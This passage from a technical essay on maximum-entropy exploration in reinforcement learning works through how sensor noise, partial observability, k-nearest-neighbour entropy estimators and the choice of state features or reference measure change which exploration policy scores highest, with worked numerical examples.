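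If there is the same amount of it in every room, H(N|s) is a constant c. The second term of the chain rule is then c whatever the agent does, and the ranking of policies is the same as without the noise. For example, if the camera adds one of 1,000 equally likely patterns of grain to each picture, every policy gains 6.91 nats and an even tour is still the best. Only the amount has to be equal. One room could have grain and another a flickering lamp, as long as their entropies match. The description also has to show clearly which room the agent is in, because noise that hides the room can change the ranking even if it is the same everywhere. (And a constant that changes nothing in the exact formula can still make the entropy harder to estimate.)

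Noise in one place does change the ranking, as with the screen. A constant added to every H(N|s) cancels out of the formula for the best time shares, so only differences between rooms matter. A room with one more nat of noise than another gets e ≈ 2.7 times as much of the agent's time. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) uses a maze of this kind, with an extra coordinate that changes at random in one room and stays at zero in the others. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis by John Aslanides, a tile next to the starting point emits random signals, and two kinds of entropy-seeking agents stop exploring to watch it. Those agents were rewarded for surprise at each step rather than for the entropy of their visits, but that reward does not depend on what the signals mean either.

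Variation can also depend on the agent's actions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent turns on with a remote control. In the test environments of *CIG* (2026), one action refreshes part of the image with unpredictable content, so the agent controls when the content changes but not what appears.

When the agent has a remote control, the effect depends on which visitation distribution the designer uses. Suppose the agent carries the remote and a small screen, each press shows one of 1,000 images at random, and the image stays until the next press. If the score is the entropy of visits averaged over many episodes, one press at the start of each episode is enough. The image then varies across episodes and contributes as much entropy as it can wherever the agent goes, so the agent can raise its score further only by covering the rooms.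 If each episode is scored separately, a press that brings up a new image adds as much to the score as walking to a new room, and it is usually quicker. Scoring episodes separately therefore makes the agent easier to distract here, although it was the better choice for finding a hidden goal.

### Observations in place of hidden states

So far the state has been a description that includes the part that matters. An actual robot has sensor readings, and its position may not be among them. Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues (2024), in *The Limits of Pure Exploration in POMDPs*, asked what happens if such an agent maximizes the entropy of its observations, X, when the designer cares about the entropy of the hidden states, S. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state, or sees it through noise.)

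Maximizing the entropy of observations does not guarantee high state entropy. If every state produces the same observation, the observation entropy is 0 for every policy, so every policy is optimal, including one that never moves. Noise causes the opposite error by making observations vary widely while the state stays the same. The state and observation entropies can differ by as much as the logarithm of the number of states or of the number of observations, whichever is larger.

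But knowing how noisy the sensors are gives a useful bound. Observations alone cannot have more entropy than states and observations together, and the chain rule splits the joint entropy into H(S) + H(X|S). Therefore

$$H(S) \ge H(X) - H(X\mid S)$$

where H(X|S) is the average entropy of the observation when the state is known, in other words the sensor noise in the states that the agent visits. A high observation entropy proves good coverage only to the extent that it exceeds this noise. What the bound leaves out is H(S|X), the uncertainty about the state that remains after an observation:

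$$H(S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S) + H(S\mid X)$$

In the building with the screen, the camera picture always identifies the room, so H(S|X) is 0 and the bound is exact. The entropy-maximizing agent has an observation entropy of 7.00 nats, of which 6.29 come from noise and 0.72 from the rooms (figures rounded). The second equation also shows why noise that hides the state is harmful even when every state has the same amount of it. H(X|S) is then constant, but H(S|X) can vary from policy to policy, so observation entropy no longer ranks policies as state entropy would.

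Zamboni and colleagues tested this in a grid of 44 cells, made up of rooms and narrow corridors. Each experiment had 16 runs, with episodes of 55 steps. One action in ten failed and moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The agent observed a cell drawn at random from around its true position. With a small average error, agents that maximized observation entropy covered the true cells almost as well as an ideal agent trained with access to them. With a larger error, they still raised the entropy of their observations but covered the true cells clearly less well than the ideal agent.

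In the third experiment, the sensors were bad in most of the environment, but reaching one corner cell gave the agent "glasses" that made all later observations exact. Agents that maximized observation entropy did not take advantage of this. When the designer knows how each state produces observations, Zamboni and colleagues correct the objective by subtracting a penalty for ambiguous observations, meaning ones that many different states could have produced. Agents trained with the penalty spent more time where observations were reliable and closed part of the gap to the ideal agent. A penalty weight below roughly 0.3 made almost no difference, and one that was too high made agents favor reliable observations over varied ones.

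The natural correction would be to subtract the noise itself, H(X|S), as in the bound. Zamboni and colleagues don't, because H(X|S) is an average over the states the agent visits, and the agent doesn't know which states those are. They derive their replacement from another bound, based on the largest singular value of the matrix of observation probabilities (the most the matrix can stretch any vector). This second bound doesn't always hold. If two states always produce the same observation, the singular value is √2, and the bound limits the gap between state entropy and observation entropy to half a bit. But an agent that divides its time equally between the two states has a state entropy of 1 bit and an observation entropy of 0, so the gap is 1 bit. The case for the penalty therefore depends on the experiments.

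The penalty also wouldn't discourage the agent from watching the screen. Each of the 1,000 images can appear in only one room, so the agent can work out exactly where it is from any of them. The screen is therefore very noisy but not ambiguous, and the agent could watch it all day with almost no penalty. In the grid, noise and ambiguity went together because the noise consisted of mistaking one cell for another.

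A companion paper by the same group, *How to Explore with Belief* (2024), gives the example of a rescue robot searching unknown terrain for an injured person. The robot could raise the entropy of its observations by turning its camera in every direction, without covering any ground. As with the idle switches, the robot controls this variation, but nobody needs it. To fix this, the paper has the agent maintain a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The program then draws states from these beliefs and rewards the agent for their entropy.

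Scoring an agent on its beliefs about where it is introduces a new source of meaningless variation, which Zamboni and colleagues call hallucination. An agent that avoids finding out where it is can keep its beliefs spread over many places and score highly without visiting them. They therefore subtract a penalty for uncertain beliefs. In small grids, including one with four identical rooms where the agent could observe only whether it was on the left or the right, the penalty led to faster learning or better final coverage of the true states. These agents had either exact beliefs or beliefs with limited added error, and they started with a list of the true states. A robot that had to work out the states for itself would still face the original question of what belongs on the list.

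### A coin flip in place of an answer

In every example so far, the agent loses coverage. The three-state environment of Viteri and colleagues shows that an agent can also lose knowledge, even when its observations are perfect and it has mastered the objective.

The unknown fact is a single number, θ, which is either 0 or 1. The agent begins in a start state and has two actions. TEST takes it to state 0 if θ is 0 and to state 1 if θ is 1. RANDOM takes it to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, whatever θ is. The agent then stays in that state forever.

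Let p be the probability that the agent chooses TEST. With discount factor γ, its share of time in the start state is 1 − γ. The state that TEST leads to gets γ(1 + p)/2 and the other one gets γ(1 − p)/2. The entropy of these three shares is

$$h(\gamma) + \gamma\,h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)$$

where h(u) is the entropy of a split into shares u and 1 − u. The first term does not depend on the policy. In the second, h has its only maximum at an even split, which requires p = 0. So every policy that maximizes state entropy chooses RANDOM with certainty, for every γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, always choosing RANDOM scores 1.07 bits and always choosing TEST scores 0.08.

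The objective penalizes TEST because its result is always the same in any one version of the environment. The agent doesn't know beforehand where it will end up, but a distribution of visits doesn't represent what the agent knows. The coin toss gives different results in different runs, so the agent gets a full bit of entropy for it.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether a record of one can be used to imitate a record of the other. Someone with a record of TEST can convincingly imitate RANDOM by tossing a coin. A record of RANDOM, however, contains no information about θ, so any imitation of TEST based on it will be wrong at least half the time for one of θ's two values. TEST is therefore strictly more informative, yet the entropy objective ranks it last. Two other exploration objectives have the same problem. In another environment in the same paper, a count bonus (over long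 enough runs) and a reward for surprising observations both favour a changing display over a one-time check of whether an alarm will ever ring.

The result depends on calculating entropy separately for each value of θ. This is the usual definition, because an agent is always in one particular environment. If the designer instead averaged the visits over both values first, TEST would also lead to each state half the time, and all policies would tie. They would also tie if entropy were calculated separately for each run, because every run consists of the start state and one other. In both versions, the objective no longer penalizes finding out about θ, but it still doesn't reward it.

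The environment is artificial: the agent can't undo its first move, and the informative action is the one with no variation. The proof doesn't establish how common this combination is. Often an agent rarely visits the places it knows least about, and then covering states evenly also helps it learn. The proof also applies only to exact maximizers, and policies very close to the maximum can behave differently. An agent that chose TEST one time in ten would lose only 0.007 of its 1.07 bits, so a learning algorithm that stopped slightly short of the optimum might well still choose TEST sometimes.

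The largest difference from practice is that Viteri and colleagues evaluate a finished policy on a single run. An algorithm such as that of Hazan and colleagues trains over many runs, returning to the start each time with the same θ. If the agent tries TEST even once during training, the record of that run contains the value of θ, and a learner would struggle to discover that RANDOM scores higher without ever trying TEST. A designer who keeps the training data for later planning, as in the two-phase scheme of Jin and colleagues, would then know θ, but one who keeps only the trained policy and lets it explore would not learn θ, however long the policy runs.

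## Estimating entropy from distances between visited states

Counting visits works in a grid world, but not for most robots or cameras. A robot that measures its position to ten decimal places almost never records the same position twice. After 1,000 steps it has visited 1,000 states once each, and the entropy of those counts is ln 1,000, whether the robot crossed a building or trembled in place. Images have the same problem. *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) shrinks Atari video game frames to 84 × 84 grey pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel there are still roughly 10^17,000 possible frames.

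A designer can divide the range of each feature into intervals and count visits to the resulting cells, as Hazan and colleagues did. But ten intervals for each of the 29 numbers that describe their four-legged robot would make 10²⁹ cells, far more than any agent could visit. Counting by cell also ignores how far apart the visits are. Four visits to four different cells have an entropy of ln 4 whether they are close together, around a point where four cells meet, or in the four corners of the room.

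Most current methods for continuous states estimate entropy from distances between visited states. A visited state's nearest neighbors are close in regions the agent visits often and far away in regions it rarely visits. *A New Estimator of Kullback–Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (2026), a statistics paper, describes this approach as a practical alternative to histograms when the number of dimensions is moderate and direct density estimates are unstable.

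### From distance to density

A continuous state x has a probability density f(x), the probability per unit of volume around x. Differential entropy is the average of −ln f(x) over the agent's visits. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative. For example, an agent that spreads its time evenly along half a metre has a density of 2 per metre, so its entropy is −ln 2, or about −0.69 nats.

To estimate the density at a visited state, pick a whole number k and find the distance ρ to the k-th nearest other visit. Berrett, Samworth and Yuan (2016), in *Efficient multivariate entropy estimation via k-nearest neighbour distances*, give the reasoning. A ball of radius ρ around the state contains k of the other visits, so with N visits in all the agent spends roughly k/N of its time there. If the density is about the same throughout the ball, that share also equals the density times the ball's volume.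 Therefore

$$f(x) \approx \frac{k}{N\,V_d\,\rho^d}$$

where V_d ρ^d is the volume of a ball of radius ρ in d dimensions. Suppose 1,000 visits are scattered over a floor and k is 5. If the fifth-nearest visit is 0.1 m away, the ball (here a circle) covers 0.031 m², and the density is about 0.16 per square metre. If it is 0.2 m away, the circle is four times as large and the density is only 0.04.

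Averaging −ln f(x) over all the visits, and adding a correction, gives the estimator:

$$\hat H = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \ln\frac{N\,V_d\,\rho_i^d}{k} \;+\; \ln k - \psi(k)$$

- N is the number of visits, and k is the number of neighbours that the designer has chosen.
- d is the dimension, meaning how many features describe a state.
- ρ_i is the straight-line distance from visit i to its k-th nearest neighbour.
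- V_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, which is π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1). It equals 2 in one dimension, π in two and about 4.19 in three. (The gamma function Γ extends factorials to fractions.)
- ψ(k) is the digamma function, which equals −0.577 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). For k = 1 it is just −0.577.

The correction, ln k − ψ(k), is needed because the distance to a neighbour depends partly on chance, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. Without it, the estimate would be too low by 0.58 nats for k = 1, 0.13 for k = 4 and 0.05 for k = 10. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses the same estimator, notes that the uncorrected version is reliable only when k and N are both large.

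Kozachenko and Leonenko published the formula for k = 1 in 1987. Exploration researchers usually cite a 2003 paper by Singh and colleagues, which covers any k. *K-Myriad* (2026) still calls this estimator a common approach.

The proofs that the estimate approaches the true entropy assume independent random visits, but each state an agent visits depends on the one before. If the agent moves slowly, the nearest neighbours of a state are often the states just before and after it, and the distance to them measures the agent's speed. An agent can also space its visits more evenly than independent random visits would be, which makes the estimate too high. For k = 1, evenly spaced visits on a line of length L give an estimate of ln L + 1.27 nats, however many there are, but no distribution on that line has an entropy above ln L. This overestimate is probably harmless for exploration, since it favours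 agents that avoid places they have just been.

### The reward in Active Pre-Training

Liu and Abbeel's method, Active Pre-Training (APT), turns the estimate into a reward for single steps. N, k, V_d and the correction shift the total by the same amount for every policy, so Liu and Abbeel drop them. What remains is a sum of terms ln ρ_i^d, one for each visit, and each term can serve as the reward for the step that led there. They also replace the distance to the k-th neighbour with an average over all k nearest neighbours, which they found more stable, and add 1 inside the logarithm. In its simplest form the reward is

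$$r(z) = \ln\Big(1 + \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k \lVert z - z_j\rVert\Big)$$

where z is the list of features of the new state and the z_j are its k nearest neighbours. For example, an agent that visits positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 once each is always 1 away from its nearest neighbour. With k = 1, it earns ln 2 = 0.69 for each visit. If it visits the same position five times, it earns ln 1 = 0 each time, whereas without the added 1 the reward would be minus infinity.

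The formula in Liu and Abbeel's paper also raises each distance to the power d. Laskin and colleagues, whose benchmark includes APT, write the reward without this exponent, and so do Ashlag and colleagues, who use only the distance to the k-th neighbour. In the original estimator, the exponent just multiplies every logarithm by d, but once 1 is added inside the logarithm, it nearly removes the reward for small distances and greatly increases the reward for large ones. With 15 features, the exponent lowers the reward for a distance of 0.5 from 0.41 to 0.00003 and raises the reward for a distance of 2 from 1.10 to 10.4.

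The added 1 also makes the ranking of policies depend on units. If one agent's visits are all 1 m from their nearest neighbours, and half of another's are 5 cm away and half 10 m, the original estimator in one dimension ranks the first agent higher whatever the units. With the added 1, the average reward is higher for the second agent if distances are in metres (1.22 against 0.69) and for the first if they are in centimetres (4.62 against 4.35). Liu and Abbeel divide the reward by its running average to keep its scale consistent, but dividing both figures by the same number doesn't change which is larger.

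The reward also fades if the number of states is finite. Liu and Abbeel prove that it approaches 0 as visits accumulate, because every state eventually has k exact copies in memory. They consider this favourable, but it makes APT behave more like a count bonus than like exact entropy.

### Following the estimate itself

An algorithm can also adjust the policy directly to raise the entropy estimate, without converting the estimate into rewards. *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate* (Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli, 2021) does this with a method called MEPOL. But a new policy would visit different states, and collecting new visits after every small adjustment would take far too long.

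MEPOL therefore reuses the old visits with new weights. The weight of a visited state depends on how much likelier the new policy is than the old one to take the actions that led there. If the new policy makes each of ten successive actions 10% likelier, the weight of the state they lead to grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, before all the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. In the density estimate, the combined weight of the k nearest neighbours replaces k/N. The distances between visited states stay the same, so only the weights change with the policy. This makes the entropy estimate a smooth function of the policy's parameters, which MEPOL can increase by gradient ascent.

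The weights become unreliable when the new policy is very different from the old one, because a few visits then account for most of the total weight. When the estimated divergence between the two visitation distributions exceeds a limit, MEPOL stops, collects a new batch of visits and starts again.

Mutti and colleagues also evaluated MEPOL by counting visits on a two-dimensional grid, because testing it only on the estimate it maximizes would favour it. By that measure, a simulated four-legged robot reached an entropy of 3.67 with MEPOL, compared with 1.92 with the algorithm of Hazan and colleagues and 1.86 with random actions. So maximizing the estimate spread out the robot's positions, at least when position was among the features.

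MEPOL avoids the changing reward that Liu and Abbeel acknowledge is a difficulty for APT. But it discards its record of visited states after each round, and the robot experiment took 20 million steps. APT can keep learning from stored experience, which Liu and Abbeel argue makes it more suitable for images.

*k-Means Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Nedergaard and Cook, 2022) reduces the computation by comparing a fixed number of cluster centres instead of individual visits. Each new state moves the closest centre slightly towards it, and an adjustment keeps the clusters about equally full, so a small cluster indicates a dense region. The exact volume of a cluster is too hard to compute, so the method uses the largest ball around the centre that fits inside the cluster. This gives an approximate lower bound on the entropy that rises as the centres move apart.

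The agent's reward is the change a new state makes to this bound, with a square root replacing the logarithm to avoid numerical problems. A state that doesn't move the centres earns no reward. The bound rests on idealized assumptions, so Nedergaard and Cook checked whether it at least ranks samples correctly. It did for random walks in 2, 4 and 64 dimensions, but took longer to settle in the higher dimensions.

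### Which visits to compare

A small k keeps the comparison local but makes each distance depend heavily on chance. Increasing k averages out some of this randomness but widens the ball, and the density is less likely to be constant over a wider region. In practice, the exact value of k seems to matter little. MEPOL used 4 neighbours in most environments and 50 in a grid world, and the full version of the MEPOL paper (2020) reports that changing k had little effect in a test with a car in a valley. Liu and Abbeel tried 3, 5 and 10.

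It matters that the neighbours are near. When Liu and Abbeel replaced the nearest neighbours with randomly chosen visits, APT's median human-normalized score on 26 Atari games fell from 47.5 to 20.8. With random visits, an agent that splits its time equally between two spots 100 m apart would be 50 m from an earlier visit on average, so it would earn a high reward despite only ever going to two places.

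The nearest neighbours also depend on which visits the algorithm searches. MEPOL searches a batch from the current policy, which matches the definition of the visitation distribution. APT searches a random minibatch from its replay buffer because, as Laskin and colleagues explain, searching the whole buffer takes a lot of computation. This mixes visits by old and new policies, and it also makes familiar states look new. In APT's robot experiments, the buffer held up to 100,000 steps and each minibatch held 512. If a full buffer contains 100 exact copies of a state, a minibatch that includes one copy includes no others about 60% of the time, so the agent can keep earning a reward for revisiting that state.

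Some methods take account of the whole buffer with less computation. ProtoRL, another method in the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, groups the buffer into clusters and measures distances to their centres. *SUN* counts the stored states within a fixed radius, instead of measuring the radius that contains a fixed number of them. It keeps a count for each stored state and adds one when a new state arrives nearby, so looking up the count later takes almost no time. Because one radius has to suit every feature, the method first puts all features on a standard scale.

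### Errors in high dimensions

*Entropy Estimation via Uniformization* (2023) points out that the density estimate assumes the density is constant inside each ball. This is reasonable for small balls, but in high dimensions the balls cannot be small. For example, a cube with a millionth of the volume of a larger 100-dimensional cube has sides 87% as long. If a million visits are spread evenly through the larger cube, each visit's nearest neighbour is therefore still far away.

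Berrett and colleagues show that for smooth densities the leading error is proportional to (k/N)^(2/d). Halving this error takes 4 times as many visits in 4 dimensions, 32 times as many in 10, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100. They find that the plain estimator typically reaches the best possible accuracy only in up to three dimensions. To fix this, they average the estimates for several values of k, using weights that cancel the largest errors. The weighted estimator reaches the best possible accuracy in any dimension if the density is smooth enough.

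The leading error in the entropy estimate depends on the shape of the density, so it can differ between policies. A constant error would be harmless because training only requires comparing the entropies of policies, but an error that differs between them can change which one appears higher. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares estimates only within one environment, with the same number of features, normalization and k, which makes the comparison fairer but cannot remove an error that varies with the policy.

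The classical formula also has trouble when features are almost functions of one another or have very different variances (Lombardi and Pant, 2015, *A non-parametric k-nearest neighbour entropy estimator*). A robot's state features can easily have both properties. MEPOL leaves velocities out of the entropy partly because these readings were spiky and could be harmful without normalization.

Irrelevant noise can distort the estimate more than any of these problems. Suppose that one feature records the agent's position and 100 others contain independent noise with variance 1, distributed the same way at every position. As the previous section explained, this noise adds the same amount to every policy's exact entropy, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it makes up almost all of the distance between visits. The squared difference between two visits averages 2 in each noisy feature, so two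 visits to the same position are typically about √200 ≈ 14.14 apart. If the agent moves by 1 between the visits, the typical distance is √201 ≈ 14.18.

Without the noise, this move would raise APT's reward for a single neighbour from 0 to 0.69. With it, the reward rises by about 0.002, from 2.717 to 2.720. Chance changes the distance between two visits by about 1 in either direction, nearly 30 times as much as the move does. The agent would have to average over a great many visits to detect that the move raises its reward.

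The algorithm also picks the wrong neighbours. In *The Curse Revisited*, Vandaele, Kang and colleagues (2021) derive the probability that the closer of two points still appears closer after noise is added. For this example, with one visit at the agent's true position and another 1 away, the formula gives 51%. The second visit would have to be more than 8 away for the probability to reach 95%.

Vandaele and colleagues show, however, that nearest neighbours can remain correct in high dimension, even when noise makes up most of the distance, provided that enough features reflect the real difference. With 10,000 noisy features and a move that shifts each by 0.5, their formula gives a probability of almost 100% that the truly nearer visit appears nearer. If the move changes only one feature, by 1, the probability is about 50%. This may be why MEPOL succeeded in a 200-dimensional grid world. The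 agent's actions there also had 200 dimensions, so the features were presumably under its control and not just noise.

Reducing the number of features before measuring distances can therefore help. Vandaele and colleagues studied cells described by the activity of 1,770 genes. When they linked each cell to its five nearest neighbours using all the genes, many links joined different branches of the cells' development. Projecting the data to two dimensions first gave much cleaner links. But a reduction helps only if it keeps the differences that somebody needs, and a projection that keeps the largest variation might keep a flickering screen instead.

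### What counts as far apart

Ordinary entropy treats any two distinct states as equally different. Suppose a state consists of a position and a colour reading. An agent that visits five positions equally often under one colour has an entropy of ln 5 = 1.61 nats, and so does an agent that stays in one position while the colour takes five values equally often. Their distance-based rewards can differ. If the positions are 0 to 4 and the colour readings are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the first agent earns 0.69 per visit, as before, while the second earns ln 11 = 2.40 per visit without moving.

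Walking as well would barely increase the second agent's reward. If its position also changed by 1 whenever the colour changed by 10, its nearest neighbours would be √101 ≈ 10.05 away, and its reward would rise by less than 0.005. With many more visits, the gaps between colour readings would shrink and position would start to matter again, but an agent that learns from small batches may never have enough visits for this to happen.

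Distances improve on counts because they measure how different two states are, which lets the estimator distinguish a robot that crosses a building from one that trembles on the spot. But the formula takes the distances as given. A change of 10 in a colour reading might matter a great deal to someone who wants to sort fruit and not at all to someone who wants to map a warehouse. With enough visits, the estimator measures the entropy of the chosen features equally well for both people, and nothing in the estimate shows that the features are wrong for one of them.

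Mutti and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of distance could strongly affect performance, and that images may need a more carefully chosen distance than the straight-line one they used. They chose the features by hand in their robot experiments, and Liu and Abbeel object that this requires knowing what each number in the state means. APT avoids this requirement by measuring distances between features that a neural network learns from images. The designer still decides what the network learns to distinguish, but no longer has to pick each feature.

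## How the description of states decides which behaviour wins

Changing the features in a state description can reverse which of two policies has the higher entropy, even if both policies behave exactly as before. For any two policies that divide their time differently, a designer can give either one the higher entropy by choosing a suitable description.

### Four rooms and some wallpaper

Suppose policy P divides its time equally among four rooms, while policy Q always stays in one of them. The wallpaper in Q's room is a display that shows eight patterns equally often, and the other three rooms have plain walls. If the state records only the room, P's state entropy is 2 bits and Q's is 0. If the state also records the pattern, Q wins with 3 bits, because it divides its time equally among eight states. P gets 2.75 bits, which is 2 from the rooms plus a quarter of 3 from the patterns, because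 it spends a quarter of its time in Q's room.

Splitting a state into m equally frequent variants adds p log m to the entropy score of a policy that spends a share p of its time in that state, by the chain rule. Lad, Sanfilippo and Agrò explain in *Extropy* (2015) that the two-variant case of this rule is one of the axioms from which Shannon derived his entropy formula.

The rule gives an exact condition for a reversal. Suppose P's entropy is G bits higher than Q's, and Q spends a share q of its time in some state where P spends a smaller share p. If the designer splits that state into m equally frequent variants, Q has the higher entropy once log₂ m exceeds G/(q − p). In the example this is 2/0.75 ≈ 2.67 bits, so seven patterns are enough. If two policies divide their time differently, each spends more time than the other in at least one state, so the designer can give either policy the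 higher entropy by splitting such a state finely enough.

A different measure of evenness would not necessarily help. Lad and colleagues propose *extropy*, −Σ (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is also highest for an even distribution but does not obey the splitting rule. With only the rooms recorded, P has an extropy of 0.86 nats and Q has 0. With the eight patterns recorded, P has 0.89 and Q has 0.93, so the ranking reverses here too. Five patterns are enough to reverse it.

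### Speed or energy

For continuous features, the effect of a new description has a simple formula. Let X be the state in the old description and f(X) the same state in the new one, where f is smooth and invertible, so that no information is lost. Then

$$h(f(X)) = h(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log|\det J(X)|\big]$$

where h is differential entropy and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches small volumes around X. In one dimension, if f doubles lengths near some point, the visits there spread over twice the length, their density halves, and −log density rises by log 2. The formula averages this change over all of the agent's visits.

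If the stretch factor is the same everywhere, every policy's score changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. This is true of all invertible linear maps. For example, recording a position in centimetres instead of metres adds ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats to every score, and a rotation adds nothing. If the stretch factor varies, the change in a policy's score depends on where the policy spends its time. Q then overtakes P exactly when its average log stretch exceeds P's by more than P's original lead. Any map with a continuous, varying stretch factor reverses the ranking of some pair of distributions, such as uniform distributions over two small patches of almost equal size that the map stretches differently.

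Suppose that a robot's speed can be anything from 0 to 1 metre per second. A slow policy spreads its time evenly over speeds from 0 to 0.6, and a fast policy does the same from 0.6 to 1. The slow policy covers the longer interval and has the higher entropy, ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51 nats compared with ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92. Now let the state record squared speed. The stretch factor is 2v, so the map compresses speeds below 0.5 and stretches those above. The average of ln 2v is −0.82 for the slow policy and +0.46 for the fast one, which is enough to reverse the ranking:

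| The state records | Slow policy (nats) | Fast policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| Squared speed | −1.33 | −0.46 |
| Logarithm of speed | 1.00 | −0.68 |

Kinetic energy is half the robot's mass times its squared speed. The factor of half the mass adds the same constant to both scores, so recording energy gives the ranking in the second row. Speed and energy contain the same information about how fast the robot is going, and both are ordinary things to record. If the robot can choose its speeds freely, the best policy also changes. It spends 40% of its time above 0.6 metres per second if the state records speed, and 64% if the state records energy.

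A very uneven policy can have the highest possible entropy if positions are measured on a suitable scale. Suppose an agent in a 10-metre corridor spends 90% of its time in the first metre and 10% in the other nine, spread evenly within each part. Measured in metres, its entropy is 0.54 nats, compared with 2.30 for an agent that spends equal time in every metre. If the scale instead stretches the first metre to nine units and squeezes the other nine metres into one, the two entropies swap, because the first agent's time is now spread evenly across the scale. A distance sensor whose voltage changes steeply at close range and hardly at all further away would produce roughly this scale.

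Polar coordinates also have a varying stretch factor. In *Entropy under disintegrations*, Vigneaux (2021) shows that switching from x and y coordinates to distance and angle lowers the entropy by the average logarithm of the distance. This favours policies that stay near the origin. On a round floor, an agent that covers the area evenly spends a quarter of its time within half the radius of the centre, because that region is a quarter of the area. An agent that maximizes entropy over distance and angle spends half its time there. A robot that records its position as range and bearing from its charging station would therefore spend more time near the station than even coverage requires.

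Standardizing a feature (subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation) is a linear map, so it keeps the ranking of policies by entropy as long as the designer uses the same two numbers for every policy. If the designer instead computes the standard deviation from each policy's own visits, a robot that trembles evenly within a millimetre gets the same entropy as one that ranges evenly over a hundred metres, because the division removes the difference in spread.

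Even rescaling a state variable by a constant can reverse which agent has the higher nearest-neighbour entropy estimate in a small sample. Suppose the state records position and temperature. Agent A makes five visits a metre apart while the temperature stays within a hundredth of a degree. Agent B stays within a centimetre while its five temperature readings are two degrees apart. With positions in metres, nearest neighbours are about 1 apart for A and 2 for B, so B has the higher estimate. With positions in centimetres, they are 100 apart for A and about 2 for B, so A has the higher estimate. If both agents kept filling their narrow strips of the state space evenly, B's exact entropy would be higher by ln 2 in either unit. But the estimate in centimetres would begin to reflect this difference only after well over 40,000 visits, when the distance between A's neighbours falls below the width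 of its strip.

### An assumed standard

When Shannon introduced continuous entropy, he pointed out that it measures randomness "relative to an assumed standard", namely the coordinate system with equal volumes given equal weight, whereas discrete entropy measures randomness absolutely.

He didn't consider this a problem, because his main results use differences between two entropies. For example, the rate at which a channel carries information is the entropy of the signal minus the entropy that remains once the receiver knows the output. Both terms average over the same signals, so a change of coordinates adds the same amount to each, and the added amounts cancel. When a designer compares two policies, each policy's entropy averages over the states that policy visits, so the added amounts generally differ and don't cancel.

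Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, objected that nobody had derived the continuous formula from the discrete one. To do so, place a large number n of points along the axis, with density n·m(x), and give each point near x the probability p(x)/(n·m(x)). The discrete entropy of these probabilities is log n plus

$$H_m(p) = -\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

The term log n is the same for every p, so Jaynes kept only the integral. The function m is a *reference measure*, the weight each region gets when visits count as perfectly even. A change of coordinates multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio and the integral stay the same. *From Physics to Statistics* (Strimmer, 2026) describes ordinary entropy as the special case in which m is uniform.

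With a reference measure that is even over speed, the slow policy wins, scoring −0.51 against the fast policy's −0.92. With a measure that is even over energy, the fast policy wins, scoring −0.46 against the slow policy's −1.33. Both results are the same whether the program stores speeds or squared speeds, but the speed engineer and the energy engineer still disagree, now about which reference measure m to use.

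Jaynes acknowledged that the conclusions depend on the choice of m. He also showed that if nothing else constrains p, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself, scaled to add up to 1. A designer who specifies m therefore specifies how the agent should ideally divide its time, and the agent comes as close as the environment allows. The target distribution in state marginal matching also specifies this ideal division.

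Discrete entropy needs a reference too. Vigneaux notes that the usual formula uses a plain count of the listed states as its reference, and that even multiplying this count by a constant shifts the entropy. In the wallpaper example, suppose the reference gives each room a weight of 1/4 and divides the decorated room's quarter equally among the eight patterns. P then matches the reference and scores 0, the maximum, while Q scores −2 bits. Omitting the wallpaper from the description doesn't change these scores. If the reference instead weights all eleven combinations of room and pattern equally, P scores −0.71 bits and Q scores −0.46.

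Jaynes's correction therefore requires the designer to state a choice that the plain formula leaves implicit, but it doesn't determine whether a wallpaper pattern should get as much weight as a room.

### An objective with both choices written down

Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, define an exploration reward that names both its features and its reference:

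$$r(s,a) = -D_{KL}\big(q_\pi(z\mid s,a)\,\|\,q^*(z)\big)$$

Here z stands for the features that the designer wants the agent to vary, and q* is the reference distribution over them. The term q_π(z|s,a) is the distribution of features the agent will encounter after taking action a in state s and then following policy π, with nearer steps weighted more. The reward reaches its maximum of 0 when this distribution matches q*. Bolland and colleagues show that most earlier maximum-entropy objectives have the same form. The features are actions for action entropy and states for state entropy, and the reference is usually uniform.

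The agent can learn q_π from stored experience because the distribution has a recursive form. It equals 1 − γ times the distribution of features at the next step, plus γ times the distribution of future features from there. Applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single distribution. The practical version doesn't correct for older policies having collected some of the data, so the distribution it learns depends partly on those policies.

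Bolland and colleagues tested the reward in small mazes. The agent's state was a picture of the whole maze plus the direction it was facing, but z contained only its position on the grid, and q* was uniform over positions. Turning on the spot therefore earned nothing. If z had included the direction, an agent could have earned up to 2 bits of entropy by facing each of the four directions equally often without leaving its cell.

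With these choices, agents often covered the positions more evenly within single episodes than agents trained on the usual discounted visitation distribution. Their coverage was slightly less even when averaged over episodes, but they learned faster. Under the best settings, adding the reward to a task reward did not significantly improve task performance.

Bolland and colleagues consider it a key limitation that performance depends on features the designer fixes in advance. They suggest learning features that carry as much information as possible, or features that predict reward. Features that predict reward depend on a task. Choosing the most informative features seems close to letting entropy choose them, and an earlier experiment shows what can go wrong when it does.

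### Similarity instead of identity

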